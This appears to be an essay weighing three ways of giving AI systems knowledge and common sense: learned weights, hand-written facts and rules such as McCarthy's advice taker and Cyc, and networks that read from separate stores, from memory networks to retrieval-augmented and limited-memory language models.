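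Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), gave a historical reason to favor learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation had been the most effective "by a large margin". Researchers usually work as if the available computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over a period slightly longer than a typical project, a method that can use the extra computation overtakes one that relies on its designers' expertise.

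In Sutton's chess example, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs.

The 1997 chess program is better evidence for general methods than for learned parameters. It was not a trained neural network, and its engineers had written the rules of chess and much of its method for judging positions by hand. Sutton's argument also doesn't cover where a system should keep its facts. A network that searches a library of documents uses computation too, and could benefit just as much from cheaper machines. But if the past pattern continues, his lesson is a reason not to spend decades writing rules for common sense by hand.

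### Learning from text or from the world

People who reject hand-written knowledge disagree about what a network should learn from. Hinton's thought vectors came from networks trained on sentences, but the *Nature* review also noted that people and animals learn mostly by observing the world, without being told the name of every object. Yann LeCun, its first author, has since used this point to argue against relying on language models. After 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he left to found AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems meant to predict what will happen in the physical world. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

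LeCun repeated the case in Seoul in October 2026. He said that language models don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). By that standard, Hinton's forecast of common sense by 2025 had failed. LeCun expects the next breakthrough to come from systems that can understand, predict and act in the physical world (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). Other researchers have also turned to world models because of the limits they see in language models (ABC News, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*).

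His favourite comparison is with driving. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing the Korea Herald, quoted him as saying that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself under all conditions (*“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He accepted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, which he described as tasks with predictable sequences.

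The comparison is good evidence that driving takes something current systems lack, but weaker evidence about whether text can teach common sense. Driving is a skill, and a language model that can't steer a car may still predict correctly what happens when a driver brakes on ice. People blind from birth acquire common sense without seeing anything, although they touch things, move around and hear the results. Text contains plenty of reports of such experience, but it tends to leave out what everyone takes for granted, and LeCun's argument seems strongest there.

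His alternative still stores what it learns in a network's weights, not in explicit facts and rules. AMI Labs uses a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, in which a network turns observations into vectors and learns to predict the vector of a missing or later part, without having to predict every pixel.

LeCun's criticism of language models supports part of the case for them. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, the Korean reporter 박 (2026) quoted him as saying that, outside mathematics and software, current AI only reproduces knowledge that people have accumulated. A model that does this from its parameters alone must have stored a good deal of that knowledge. LeCun disputes that such a model understands the world well enough to predict what will happen in it.

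### What would count against the position

A supporter of the view, in a passage reproduced in *Connectionist AI*, asked critics to state "in a clearly decideable way" what they think these networks won't be able to learn. Supporters owe the same kind of statement, since they can excuse any failure by saying that a bigger network would manage. Their arguments commit them to at least these expectations:

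- Larger networks with more training should answer more closed-book questions correctly, including questions about facts that the training text rarely mentions. If progress stopped at well-known facts, that would count against the claim that weights are enough.
- A fact should carry over to other wordings and to closely related questions. A model that can name a woman's son should also be able to name the son's mother. Repeated failures of this kind would suggest that it has stored sentences and not facts.
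- A model should pass tests like the one with the invented dax. If its accuracy collapsed whenever the familiar names disappeared, the earlier successes would look like recall.
- Hand-written rules should help less as networks get more computation. A lasting advantage for systems with such rules, at equal cost, would count against Sutton's argument.
- If text is enough, models trained only on text should learn to predict everyday physical events that nobody has described. If they keep failing while networks trained on video succeed, LeCun is right about the source of common sense, and the knowledge can still be in the weights.

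## The case for explicit facts and rules

People argued for writing knowledge down explicitly long before anyone trained networks end to end. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1960), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed the advice taker, a program that would keep its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and improve whenever someone gave it a new one. He wanted programs to learn from experience as well as people do, but he thought a program could learn only what it could also be told, so he first worked on how to tell a program things.

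### The advice taker's trip to the airport

By McCarthy's definition, a program has common sense if it can work out, without help, a wide enough range of the obvious conclusions that follow from its existing knowledge and from anything new that someone tells it. In his example, he is sitting at his desk at home, his car is at home too, and he wants to be at the airport. The program has facts such as at(desk, home), at(car, home) and walkable(home), and a rule about walking:

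$$\text{walkable}(x),\ \text{at}(y,x),\ \text{at}(z,x),\ \text{at}(I,y)\ \rightarrow\ \text{can}(\text{go}(y,z,\text{walking}))$$

In words, if $x$ is a walkable place that contains both $y$ and $z$, and I am at $y$, then I can walk from $y$ to $z$. With home as $x$, the desk as $y$ and the car as $z$, the program derives that he can walk to the car. From a similar rule about driving, it derives that he can drive to the airport, because his home and the airport are in the same county. The program chains the two steps and concludes that he should now walk to the car.

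When McCarthy presented the advice taker, nobody had programmed it, and the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel told the audience that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He objected that the example's conclusion didn't really follow, because a taxi might be cheaper or the traveller might cancel the flight. He thought the decisive question was how a machine with millions of facts would pick out the few that mattered. McCarthy replied that he had meant the example only to show the kind of reasoning involved, and that he expected researchers to add complexity easily once they had solved its conceptual difficulties.

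### Finding and correcting a fact

Doug Lenat started Cyc, the hand-written collection of common-sense knowledge, in 1984. Near the end of his life, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus defended explicit knowledge against language models in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). They wanted a program to answer "Why?" repeatedly until it reached basic facts with known sources.

They illustrated this with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The program has six rules:

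- A daughter is one of a person's children.
- People love their children.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Learning that a loved one has accomplished something significant makes a person happy.
- Happy people smile.

The program assumes that the person isn't smiling and combines the rules with the situation until it reaches a contradiction, so it rejects the assumption. These steps also explain its answer. If the answer is wrong, someone can look for the false rule and change it.

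A network doesn't store a fact as a sentence that can be edited. McCarthy had already listed "nerve nets" among the representations in which a small change to an abstract idea doesn't correspond to a simple change in the representation. He compared them to a set of blueprints for a human being, where a random alteration usually produces a wart or parts that don't meet.

A supporter of networks can answer that we trust plenty of people whose brains we can't inspect. We judge a doctor mostly by results, and Lenat and Marcus admitted that they were asking for more than people usually ask of each other. A trace also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. The six rules are true only by default, meaning they usually hold. If each held 95 per cent of the time and their failures were independent, all six would hold together only 74 per cent of the time. Lenat and Marcus reported that Cyc often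 produced arguments a hundred steps long. Even if each step held 99 per cent of the time, all hundred would hold together only 37 per cent of the time.

Still, Cyc's trace lets someone check the doubtful steps. When a doctor asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer, it cited a convincing article that didn't exist. A justification that a model writes afterwards may be unrelated to how it reached the answer, whereas the trace records the rules Cyc used.

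### One rule for many cases

McCarthy thought it would be cheating to start the advice taker with facts like "one can drive from his home to the airport". A county with $n$ places would have $n(n-1)/2$ such facts, or 499,500 for a thousand places. A few rules cover all of these facts and also apply to any place added later.

Cyc used general rules in place of separate facts on a larger scale. A program could conclude that Bullwinkle the Moose isn't Mickey Mouse from a stored fact that no moose is a mouse. But covering just the 10,000 most common kinds of living things this way would take roughly a hundred million facts. Cyc's builders instead connected it to the standard biological classification and added the single rule that two groups share no members unless one is a subgroup of the other.

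Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, considered reasoning about time largely solved because explicit rules can handle it. For example, if Mozart was born before Beethoven and died at a younger age, a program can use simple inequalities to infer that Mozart died first. The same inference works for any two people, including invented ones. A network trained on examples lacks this guarantee. If it has learned the pattern from famous composers, someone still has to test whether it applies the pattern to people absent from its training data.

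Rules about everyday life have exceptions. Even "every person has an older mother" must fail somewhere, or there would already have been infinitely many people. Cyc handled conflicts between rules by collecting arguments for and against an answer and generally preferring the more specific ones. For example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but Lenat and Marcus supposed that most residents of Vitoria speak Basque. Cyc would then prefer the more specific argument and conclude that Fred from Vitoria probably speaks Basque.

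It is also hard to decide how general a rule should be. Davis and Marcus gave the example that sticking a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot but not in the pin. A rule about sharp objects would have to cover a nail in wood, a finger through a knitted mitten, and a pin in water, where the hole fills at once. They knew of no general solution. A program could instead compare each new case with similar old ones, but they argued that someone would then have to choose which features to compare. That objection seems weak against networks, because Hinton's family network learned "generation" and "branch of the family" without anyone choosing them.

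Bar-Hillel's question about finding the relevant facts also remains, since a program may never reach an answer even when its rules cover the case in principle. Cyc expresses its knowledge in a very rich logic, which a general theorem prover can in principle reason over, but far too slowly. Its builders added specialised reasoners, more than 1,100 by 2023, including one for balancing chemical equations, and kept the general prover as a last resort. Lenat disclosed that more than a million queries in a row had reached the prover and run out of time. He had quietly switched it off about a decade earlier, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

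### Knowledge that people leave out

Language models learn from what people write, and people rarely write down what everyone knows. Lenat and Marcus searched the web for "Do people believe that cats can breathe?" and found millions of related pages but no answer. They also reported that ChatGPT answered incorrectly when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe.

Cyc's builders looked for this missing knowledge in the assumptions behind ordinary sentences. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers understand that "its" refers to the horse. If "roof" replaces "head", "its" refers to the barn. Readers can tell because they know that horses have heads and barns have roofs. The builders would generalise each such fact as far as they safely could before entering it, for instance from "horses have heads" to "animals have heads".

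Davis and Marcus added that much of common sense concerns rare situations. A robot waiter shouldn't serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach in it, but few texts mention this and the situation will seldom arise. They expected systems that learn from common cases to improve quickly at first and then stall.

But text can contain evidence for a fact it never states. People write about cats panting, choking and needing oxygen at the vet's, and a network that predicts such sentences well has a lot of evidence that cats breathe. Davis and Marcus themselves noted that the robot wouldn't need to know the cockroach fact in advance if it could infer it from more general knowledge. The same applies to a network, so the argument from silence depends on the separate claim that networks can't make such inferences. One wrong answer from a 2023 chatbot is weak evidence for that claim.

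### Right answers from cheap tricks

In a 2013 lecture, the computer scientist Hector Levesque asked whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. A person can work out that a crocodile's legs are too short for the hedges, but a program can answer "no" simply because it finds no mention of a crocodile in a steeplechase. Levesque called this a cheap trick, since it would give the same answer about a gazelle. He worried that researchers were rewarding programs for such tricks and learning nothing about the knowledge that people use.

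The shortcut is the closed-world assumption, which the small cat-and-wings program also used to decide that a cat has no wings. So explicit systems, like trained networks, can be right for poor reasons, but a person can read an explicit program and see where it made the assumption.

Davis and Marcus found Google Translate relying on a similar shortcut in June 2015. It correctly translated "working" into the German for "labouring" in "The electrician is working" and for "functioning" in "The telephone is working". When they put several words between the subject and the verb, it used "functioning" for the electrician and "labouring" for the telephone. The program had apparently relied on which words occur near each other.

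This is good evidence about the 2015 translation program. Transformers, which appeared two years later, can connect "electrician" to "working" across the words between them, so the shortcut's failure doesn't show a limit of networks in general. Critics who reply that a longer pattern is still only a pattern need a test that patterns alone can't pass. Levesque, Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed one, the Winograd schema, a pair of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to.

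### John loves Mary and Mary loves John

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made a more basic objection in 1988. They didn't deny that a network could learn particular facts. They argued that networks couldn't explain why the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think certain others. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This property is called systematicity. A tourist with a phrasebook may be able to say one sentence and not the other, but people don't understand their own language like that.
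2. If thoughts are built from parts, this is easy to explain. Both thoughts contain John, Mary and loving, and they differ only in who has which role. A mind that can build the first already has everything it needs for the second.
3. A network need not have such parts. It could have one unit for "John loves Mary" and no unit for "Mary loves John", and training could produce the first ability without the second.
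4. A network could instead switch on separate units for John, loving and Mary. But the same three units would be on for both thoughts, so it couldn't tell who loves whom.
5. A network that does represent the parts and their roles is just a way of building a symbol system out of units and weights. Then the symbolic theory does the explaining.

Hinton's family network had one set of units for people in questions and another for people in answers. When it learned that Jennifer was one of Colin's aunts, the weights from Colin's input unit changed, but its answer to "Who is Jennifer's nephew?" depended on the weights into a separate output unit for Colin. The network could learn both facts, but nothing in its design guaranteed that learning the first would teach it the second.

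Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, replied that vectors can encode roles without separate symbols. His method, the tensor product, multiplies the vector for each thing by a vector for its role and adds the results. Leaving out "loves", which is the same in both sentences, and writing $J$ for John, $M$ for Mary, $a$ for the one who loves and $p$ for the one who is loved:

$$\text{John loves Mary} = J a^{\top} + M p^{\top} \qquad \text{Mary loves John} = M a^{\top} + J p^{\top}$$

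Let $J$ and $a$ both be $(1,0)$, and let $M$ and $p$ both be $(0,1)$. The two sentences become

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the vectors for John and Mary would give $(1,1)$ for both sentences. The tensor product gives the sentences different tables, and a network can recover who does the loving by multiplying each table by $a$. The first table gives $(1,0)$, which is John, and the second gives $(0,1)$, which is Mary. With longer vectors that aren't mostly zeros, each number in the table depends on several people and roles, so no single number represents John.

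This answers the fourth step and shows that a network can represent structure. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that it doesn't answer the third step, since a designer could just as well build a network without this encoding. That is true, but symbolic programs have the same problem, since a programmer can write a grammar in which "John" can only be a subject. In both cases, systematicity comes from a particular design or course of training.

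A logical guarantee may not matter much for the narrower question of whether networks can learn facts and reason with them. A network that reliably handles both sentences after training is useful even if another network might not. The 1988 argument is still a reason to test reversed and recombined sentences, as experimenters have since done, rather than assume that a network that handles one will handle the other.

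### Forty years of Cyc

Cyc is the largest attempt to put explicit knowledge representation into practice. Lenat planned it as a ten-year project. According to Davis and Marcus, his team would encode 400 sample articles from a desk encyclopaedia, along with all the background knowledge a reader needs to understand them. The team seems to have dropped that target fairly early. Lenat expected that, with enough encoded knowledge, Cyc would eventually learn by reading and then by running its own experiments.

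Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, estimated that the project produced about 30 million assertions, took 2,000 person-years of work and cost $200 million, or a little under $7 an assertion. Liu called it a failure because the breakthrough to independent learning that Lenat had repeatedly predicted never came.

Cyc had practical uses, including web search, question answering and intelligence analysis. Lenat and Marcus described a project with the Cleveland Clinic that started from statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases. Cyc tried to find a causal chain behind each link. One chain ran from a mutation through a protein and a chemical reaction to early osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient should have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the database. This is an advantage of explicit reasoning, since a correlation alone gives no such intermediate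 prediction to test. But Lenat and Marcus gave no figures for how often the chains proved correct.

Even people who like the approach complain mainly about that lack of figures. Davis and Marcus found no published systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do, and few published examples of its common-sense reasoning. They also reported outside researchers' complaints about the version released for research, which divided its knowledge into more than 20,000 contexts, nested up to 50 levels deep. They judged that Cyc had influenced AI research much less than simpler resources such as Wikipedia had.

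Yejin Choi, who studies common sense in AI, told Communications of the ACM that other researchers couldn't easily assess Cyc's proprietary projects, and that its abstract notation made the knowledge hard to interpret or extend. Choi has instead argued for reasoning in ordinary language and for combining symbolic and neural knowledge. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which shares many of Lenat's aims, said Cyc's reception outside the company was lukewarm, possibly because its system was closed.

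Defenders distinguish the principle of giving AI explicit knowledge from Cyc, Lenat's project to do so. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed "wholeheartedly" that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world, but treated how to encode it as a separate question. Sowa (2026) wrote that he and Lenat had agreed on the fundamental issues, although Cyc's builders coded knowledge by hand and his own systems derive it from various sources. His company has since added language models. Knees (2026), in *Linas Labor*, a newsletter of the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, compared the work on Cyc to the labour of Sisyphus but thought it could now be the key to more accurate AI models.

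Extracting explicit facts automatically avoids the work of coding them by hand but introduces errors of its own. By 2015 a program called NELL had collected 89 million candidate facts from the web and assigned high confidence to about 2 million of them. It listed 9,047 amphibians but no poems, and it classified "louis_pasteur_and_robert_koch" as a single scientist with 99.6 per cent confidence.

Cyc clearly failed by Lenat's own forecast, but it is weaker evidence that explicit knowledge can't work, because its builders never published the tests that would show where it succeeded and where it failed. Without those tests, its defenders can't cite it as a success either. Lenat and Marcus conceded that Cyc's knowledge was often not deep or broad enough, that it handled language less well than chatbots, and that it was often too slow. They wanted to combine Cyc with language models rather than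 replace them.

Lenat died in August 2023, a month after the date on that paper. His company, Cycorp, now offers Cyc for hospital operations and supply chains. Cyc's entry in the G2 software directory lists tasks such as assigning billing codes and contesting denied insurance claims. These tasks are narrower than general common sense, but they suit a system that can give its reasons, because a hospital that disputes a denial has to explain why the insurer was wrong.

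Marcus continued this criticism in a June 2025 newsletter essay, arguing that language models fail because they don't build and maintain reliable models of the world. In one of his examples, a model could recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves. A program with an explicit board and written rules can't make that mistake. The example shows that stating a rule and following it are different abilities in a network, but it doesn't show whether more training would teach it to do both.

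## The case for a learned model that reads from a separate store

A system that combines a language model with a store of facts doesn't need anything as elaborate as Cyc, which Lenat and Marcus wanted to join to language models. Since 2014, researchers have built networks that learn from examples how to read a question and word an answer, but fetch the facts from a store outside their weights. Someone can correct a fact by editing an entry, as in a knowledge base, and nobody has to write a grammar or rules of inference.

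### A network with a list of sentences

Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014), in *Memory Networks*, proposed an early design of this kind. They pointed out that a recurrent network compresses whatever it reads into vectors, and that such networks have trouble even repeating a sequence they have just read. Their alternative was to keep every sentence in its own slot and train a network to find the useful ones. In their example story, Joe and Fred go to the kitchen. Joe picks up the milk, travels to the office, leaves the milk and goes to the bathroom. To answer "Where is the milk now?", the program takes four steps:

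1. It stores each sentence of the story, unchanged, in the next free slot.
2. It scores every stored sentence against the question and picks the best match, "Joe left the milk".
3. It adds that sentence to the question and scores the stored sentences again. The best match is now "Joe travelled to the office", the last place Joe went before leaving the milk.
4. It scores every word in its vocabulary against the question and the two sentences, and outputs the best one, "office".

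The score for a question $x$ and a stored sentence $y$ is

$$s(x,y)=\Phi_x(x)^{\top}U^{\top}U\,\Phi_y(y)$$

Here $\Phi_x$ and $\Phi_y$ list the words in each text, and $U$ is a table of weights that turns each list into a short vector. Training adjusts $U$ until the right sentence outscores the others by a set margin. The store contains the story, while $U$ contains what the network has learned about which sentences matter to which questions. Extra features encode which sentences are older, which matters because Joe may have moved.

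Weston and colleagues tested the design on stories from a simulated world with four people, three objects and five rooms. On the hardest questions, the memory network answered 99.9 per cent correctly and an LSTM answered 29 per cent. A memory network that could retrieve only one sentence answered 44.4 per cent correctly, so the second lookup mattered a great deal. The comparison is a little unfair to the LSTM, because the memory network was trained with labels showing which sentences supported each answer, and an LSTM can't easily use those labels.

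They also gave the trained network a story about Bilbo, Frodo and a ring, with names and places it had never seen. The network correctly placed the ring at Mount Doom. This is close to the test with the invented dax, but it was only one short story, built from the same sentence patterns as the simulation.

The same design could search 14 million triples extracted from web pages, such as (milne, authored, winnie-the-pooh). Comparing a question with all of them was slow, so Weston and colleagues grouped words with similar vectors and searched only the triples in matching groups. This made lookup about 80 times faster with little loss of accuracy. A version that combined the triples with the simulated stories could answer that the milk Fred had picked up was now in the office and that milk comes from a cow, but its answer to what milk tastes like was "milk taste like milk".

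### Averaging instead of choosing

Picking a single best sentence makes end-to-end training difficult. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the same sentence in first place, so an error in the answer doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. The first memory networks therefore needed someone to label the supporting sentences.

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, replaced the choice with a weighted average. Their network turns the question into a vector $u$ and each stored sentence into two vectors, $m_i$ for matching and $c_i$ for content. It then computes

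$$p_i=\frac{e^{u^{\top}m_i}}{\sum_j e^{u^{\top}m_j}} \qquad\qquad o=\sum_i p_i c_i$$

Suppose three sentences match the question with scores of 3, 1 and 0. Their shares $p_i$ are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the result $o$ is mostly the first sentence's content. If the second sentence was the useful one, a slightly higher score for it would slightly improve the answer, so training can raise that score without a label marking the useful sentence. For another lookup, the network adds $o$ to $u$ and uses the sum as its new question.

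This version learned from questions and answers alone, but it made somewhat more mistakes on a set of synthetic tasks than the one trained with labels. Its answers are also harder to trace to a single sentence, because each draws on a blend of all of them, though the shares show which sentences counted most. Transformers use the same kind of weighted average, called attention, over the words in their input.

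### What the 300 questions measured

In *Neural Generative Question Answering*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2015) stated the case against relying on weights most directly. They called it "practically impossible" to store all the knowledge in a network with the precision and coverage that real questions need. They argued that networks are good at smooth patterns that many examples share, such as the different ways of asking someone's height, but poor at isolated items, such as the height itself.

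Yin and colleagues extracted 11 million triples from Chinese encyclopaedia sites and built a network, GenQA, that could consult them. For a question like "How tall is Yao Ming?", it first collects the triples whose subject appears in the question, then scores each against the question. As it writes the answer, it decides at every word whether to use ordinary vocabulary or the store:

$$p(y_t)=p(z_t=0)\,p_{\text{language}}(y_t)+p(z_t=1)\,p_{\text{store}}(y_t)$$

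The switch $z_t$ is 0 for an ordinary word and 1 for an entry from the store. If the network gives the store a probability of 0.9 at some point in the sentence, and the height triple a probability of 0.8 among the candidates, then "2.29m" gets a probability of 0.72. The words "He is" come from the language part. Because the model adds the two parts together, training can adjust both at once, as in the end-to-end memory network.

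The comparison on 300 questions included the Neural Responding Machine, the network Shang and colleagues had built for Weibo posts. Yin and colleagues retrained it on the same questions and answers as GenQA, but gave it no access to the triples.

| System | What it used to answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Responding Machine | Its weights only | 19% |
| Keyword retrieval | Triples, matched by words | 36% |
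| Embedding method | Triples, matched by learned vectors | 45% |
| GenQA, simpler matching | Triples, with a written answer | 47% |
| GenQA, stronger matching | Triples, with a written answer | 52% |

Yin and colleagues divided their data by triple, so none of the facts in the test appeared in the training questions and answers. The first row therefore measures how well the Neural Responding Machine answers questions about facts it was never trained on. When asked which country the footballer Xavi plays for, it answered France. GenQA correctly answered Spain because it could look up the triple. This shows the benefit of having access to the missing facts, but it isn't evidence that weights can't store facts they were trained on.

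Yin and colleagues didn't report testing the network's storage by asking it about the 58,019 triples behind its training examples, so their experiment leaves their claim about storage open. It does show the value of lookup for new facts, although the setup favoured lookup. They collected questions from the web and kept only those that they could match to a triple in the knowledge base, so the answer was normally there. The ranking of the best three systems is also less certain than it looks, because a score near 50 per cent on 300 questions has a margin of error of almost six percentage points.

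GenQA's mistakes show why it is hard to keep all the facts in a store. It correctly said that Swift wrote *Gulliver's Travels* but called him French. "Swift" came from a triple, and "French" came from the network's learned associations with "writer". About 8 per cent of its correct answers had unsuitable words around the right fact. A network that writes fluent sentences has learned which words go together, and some of those associations amount to factual claims.

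*Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks* (2015) describes a test of whether a network can use new facts without further training. The researchers stored Freebase, a large knowledge base, and trained a network to query it. After training, they added facts extracted from the web. Adding facts to an ordinary network would mean training it again.

### Restaurant tips and common sense in conversation

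When a user says they are going to a restaurant, a conversation network without a store may wish them a great time, while a friend would recommend a dish. *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model* (Ghazvininejad, Brockett and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt to give a network this kind of knowledge, using 1.1 million customer tips from Foursquare, a site where people comment on restaurants and other businesses. The program finds the business named in the message, selects its ten most relevant tips and combines them by weighted averaging. It was trained on 23 million general Twitter conversations and another million about places with tips.

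The BLEU score, which measures how much a reply's wording overlaps with what a person wrote, rose from 0.55 to 1.08. Both scores are very low on a scale that goes up to 100, as is common for open conversation. Only about half of this gain came from the tips, since a version trained on the extra million conversations without tips reached 0.80.

Human judges give clearer evidence that the tips help. They preferred the version with tips for informativeness by 0.521 to 0.479, a small but statistically significant difference. The version with only the extra conversations showed no such gain. The judges found no significant difference in how well the replies suited the conversation.

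Ghazvininejad and colleagues could add new tips without retraining the whole system. But they called any snippet of text a "fact", including opinions and mistakes. Replying to one user, a variant of their system described the food at a favourite place as great and the service as "lackluster", apparently by combining tips from customers who disagreed. An explicit knowledge base can also contain contradictions, but its builders can write a rule to detect them.

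Young, Cambria and colleagues (2017), in *Augmenting End-to-End Dialogue Systems with Commonsense Knowledge*, used ConceptNet, a collection of everyday triples, such as that a dog is a pet, which is closer to Cyc. Their program had to pick the real reply to a Twitter message from ten candidates, nine of them chosen at random. It gathered the triples for every concept in the message, about 150 on average, and for each candidate used the triple that matched it best. An LSTM picked the right reply 73.6 per cent of the time without ConceptNet and 77.5 per cent with it. People picked it 87 per cent of the time, so the triples closed a little under a third of the gap between the LSTM and people.

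In one success, the triple stating that "bonjour" is French for "hello" led the program to choose a reply about improving someone's French, where the plain LSTM had chosen "yeah me too!". Young and colleagues conceded that the gains were not spectacular, even though they had tested only messages that mentioned at least one concept in ConceptNet. The plain LSTM also correctly answered a question about the colour of shoes with "very pale pink or black", without the triple linking pink to colour. They took this as evidence that its parameters already encoded some common sense. The store probably helped so little because much of what ConceptNet contains is also implicit in a million conversations.

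### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation brings the same idea to large language models. A program searches a collection of documents for passages related to a user's question and puts the best ones before the question. The model then writes its answer from the combined text, and the user can check the passages.

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) measured how much retrieved text helped a small model, GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. With the four most relevant Wikipedia articles, it completed 75.8 per cent of short factual statements correctly, compared with 28.4 per cent without them. When it wrote whole biographies, the share of its claims supported by a trusted source rose only from 15.2 to 20.1 per cent. Finding one missing word in a passage is much easier than keeping a page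 of prose consistent with several articles. Zhao and colleagues also observed that irrelevant text often distracted small models.

Retrieval also leaves in place the facts a model learned in training. If its training text named one chief executive and the retrieved article names another, the model may still output the old name. Ordinary training rewards it for predicting names from memory, but users expect it to ignore that memory whenever a document disagrees.

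### Training a model to look facts up

Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the training itself. In their design, now known as a limited-memory language model, another model first goes through Wikipedia and marks the facts. This produced a database of 54.6 million triples and a training text with lookups written into it. Before the name of Napoleon's birthplace, for instance, the text contains a request for that fact, followed by the value from the database. Training then leaves those values out of the objective:

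$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t\notin M}\log p_{\theta}(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The sum is the usual one for next-word prediction, except that it skips the positions $M$ that hold looked-up values. The model has to learn when to request a birthplace and how to continue the sentence afterwards, but training does not reward it for memorising "Ajaccio". When the trained model writes text for a user, a program looks up each request in the database and inserts the closest match.

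The 382-million-parameter model wrote biographies that were 31.9 per cent accurate, compared with 14 per cent for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34 per cent. When Zhao and colleagues disconnected the database from their model, its score fell to 12.8 per cent.

However, the model without its database still completed 38.5 per cent of the short factual statements correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the ordinary model. Some of the correct answers, such as a person's profession, may be easy guesses from the rest of the sentence, but Zhao and colleagues accept that some facts remain in the weights.

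The separate store made facts easy to remove. In a test with invented authors, deleting the entries for some of them made the model behave much like one that had never had those facts. This didn't harm its other abilities, whereas the best competing method, which retrains the weights, did some damage. But the lookups add words that the model has to process, the search sometimes returns the wrong entry, and a triple can't easily hold an explanation or a chain of events.

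*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed the restriction to triples. Where a fact belongs, the model produces a marker and uses its internal vector at that marker to query the store. Each entry in the store pairs a key vector with a piece of text from a known document. A model with 360 million parameters predicted text better than one of the same size trained on 40 times as much data, and on a test of short factual questions it matched GPT-4o mini and beat Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is an impressive result for the combined system, but it doesn't show how many facts 360 million weights could hold, since the training was designed to keep facts out of them.

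### Removing the names

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) took a cruder approach. Before training, they replaced the names of people, places, organisations and the like with labels, so a sentence about Barack Obama's birth became one about "Person74". The model could still learn how sentences about births work, but not who was born where. They trained ordinary models on the unaltered text for comparison.

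For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, closed-book accuracy on one set of factual statements dropped from 34.7 to 3.9 per cent. Cohen and colleagues report the same very low closed-book average when they left the real names in the questions. This suggests that the drop didn't come from the test, where labels such as Person74 normally also replaced names and made the people impossible to identify.

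The model without names made better use of documents. In a larger training run, with passages from Wikipedia supplied, its score on questions that people had put to Google rose from 35.7 to 44.9. It also declined to answer in 19 per cent of cases instead of 11. Masking random words gave only a small improvement, so the benefit seems to come from hiding the names and not just from making training harder. The drawback is that the model has little knowledge to fall back on if the search fails completely. The developer also has to hide the names from the start of training. When Cohen and colleagues continued training an ordinary model on text without names, its average closed-book accuracy fell only from 34.1 to 28.5 per cent.

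"Knowledgeless" is an exaggeration, since the method hides names such as Paris but leaves every sentence about cats, glasses and stone floors in the training text. The models did better than ordinary ones on three tests of common-sense reasoning, including one about physical objects. These designs move names, dates and places out of the weights but leave most everyday knowledge in them, so they give little support to the claim that common sense needs a separate store, even if they suggest that facts such as birthplaces do.

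### Which stores are explicit?

The stores in these systems meet the conditions for an explicit representation to different degrees.

| Store | Can people read the entries? | Can someone correct one fact directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Triples, as in Yin and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Plain text, as in Weston and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but other passages may repeat the error |
| Text found by vector keys, as in Feldman and colleagues | Yes, but not the keys | Yes, with the same difficulty |
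| Learned vectors only | No | No |

Triples clearly qualify as an explicit knowledge representation. Plain text also qualifies for looking up facts, and it has an advantage over triples because, as Weston and colleagues pointed out, turning documents into triples may discard detail that a later question needs. But a program can't apply a written rule to a sentence as easily as to a triple. Joe's story doesn't state that milk stays where someone leaves it. The memory network learned from a few thousand examples to answer as if the story did, and whatever it learned is in its weights. McCarthy and Lenat wanted both facts and inferences to be explicit, and the memory network makes only the facts explicit.

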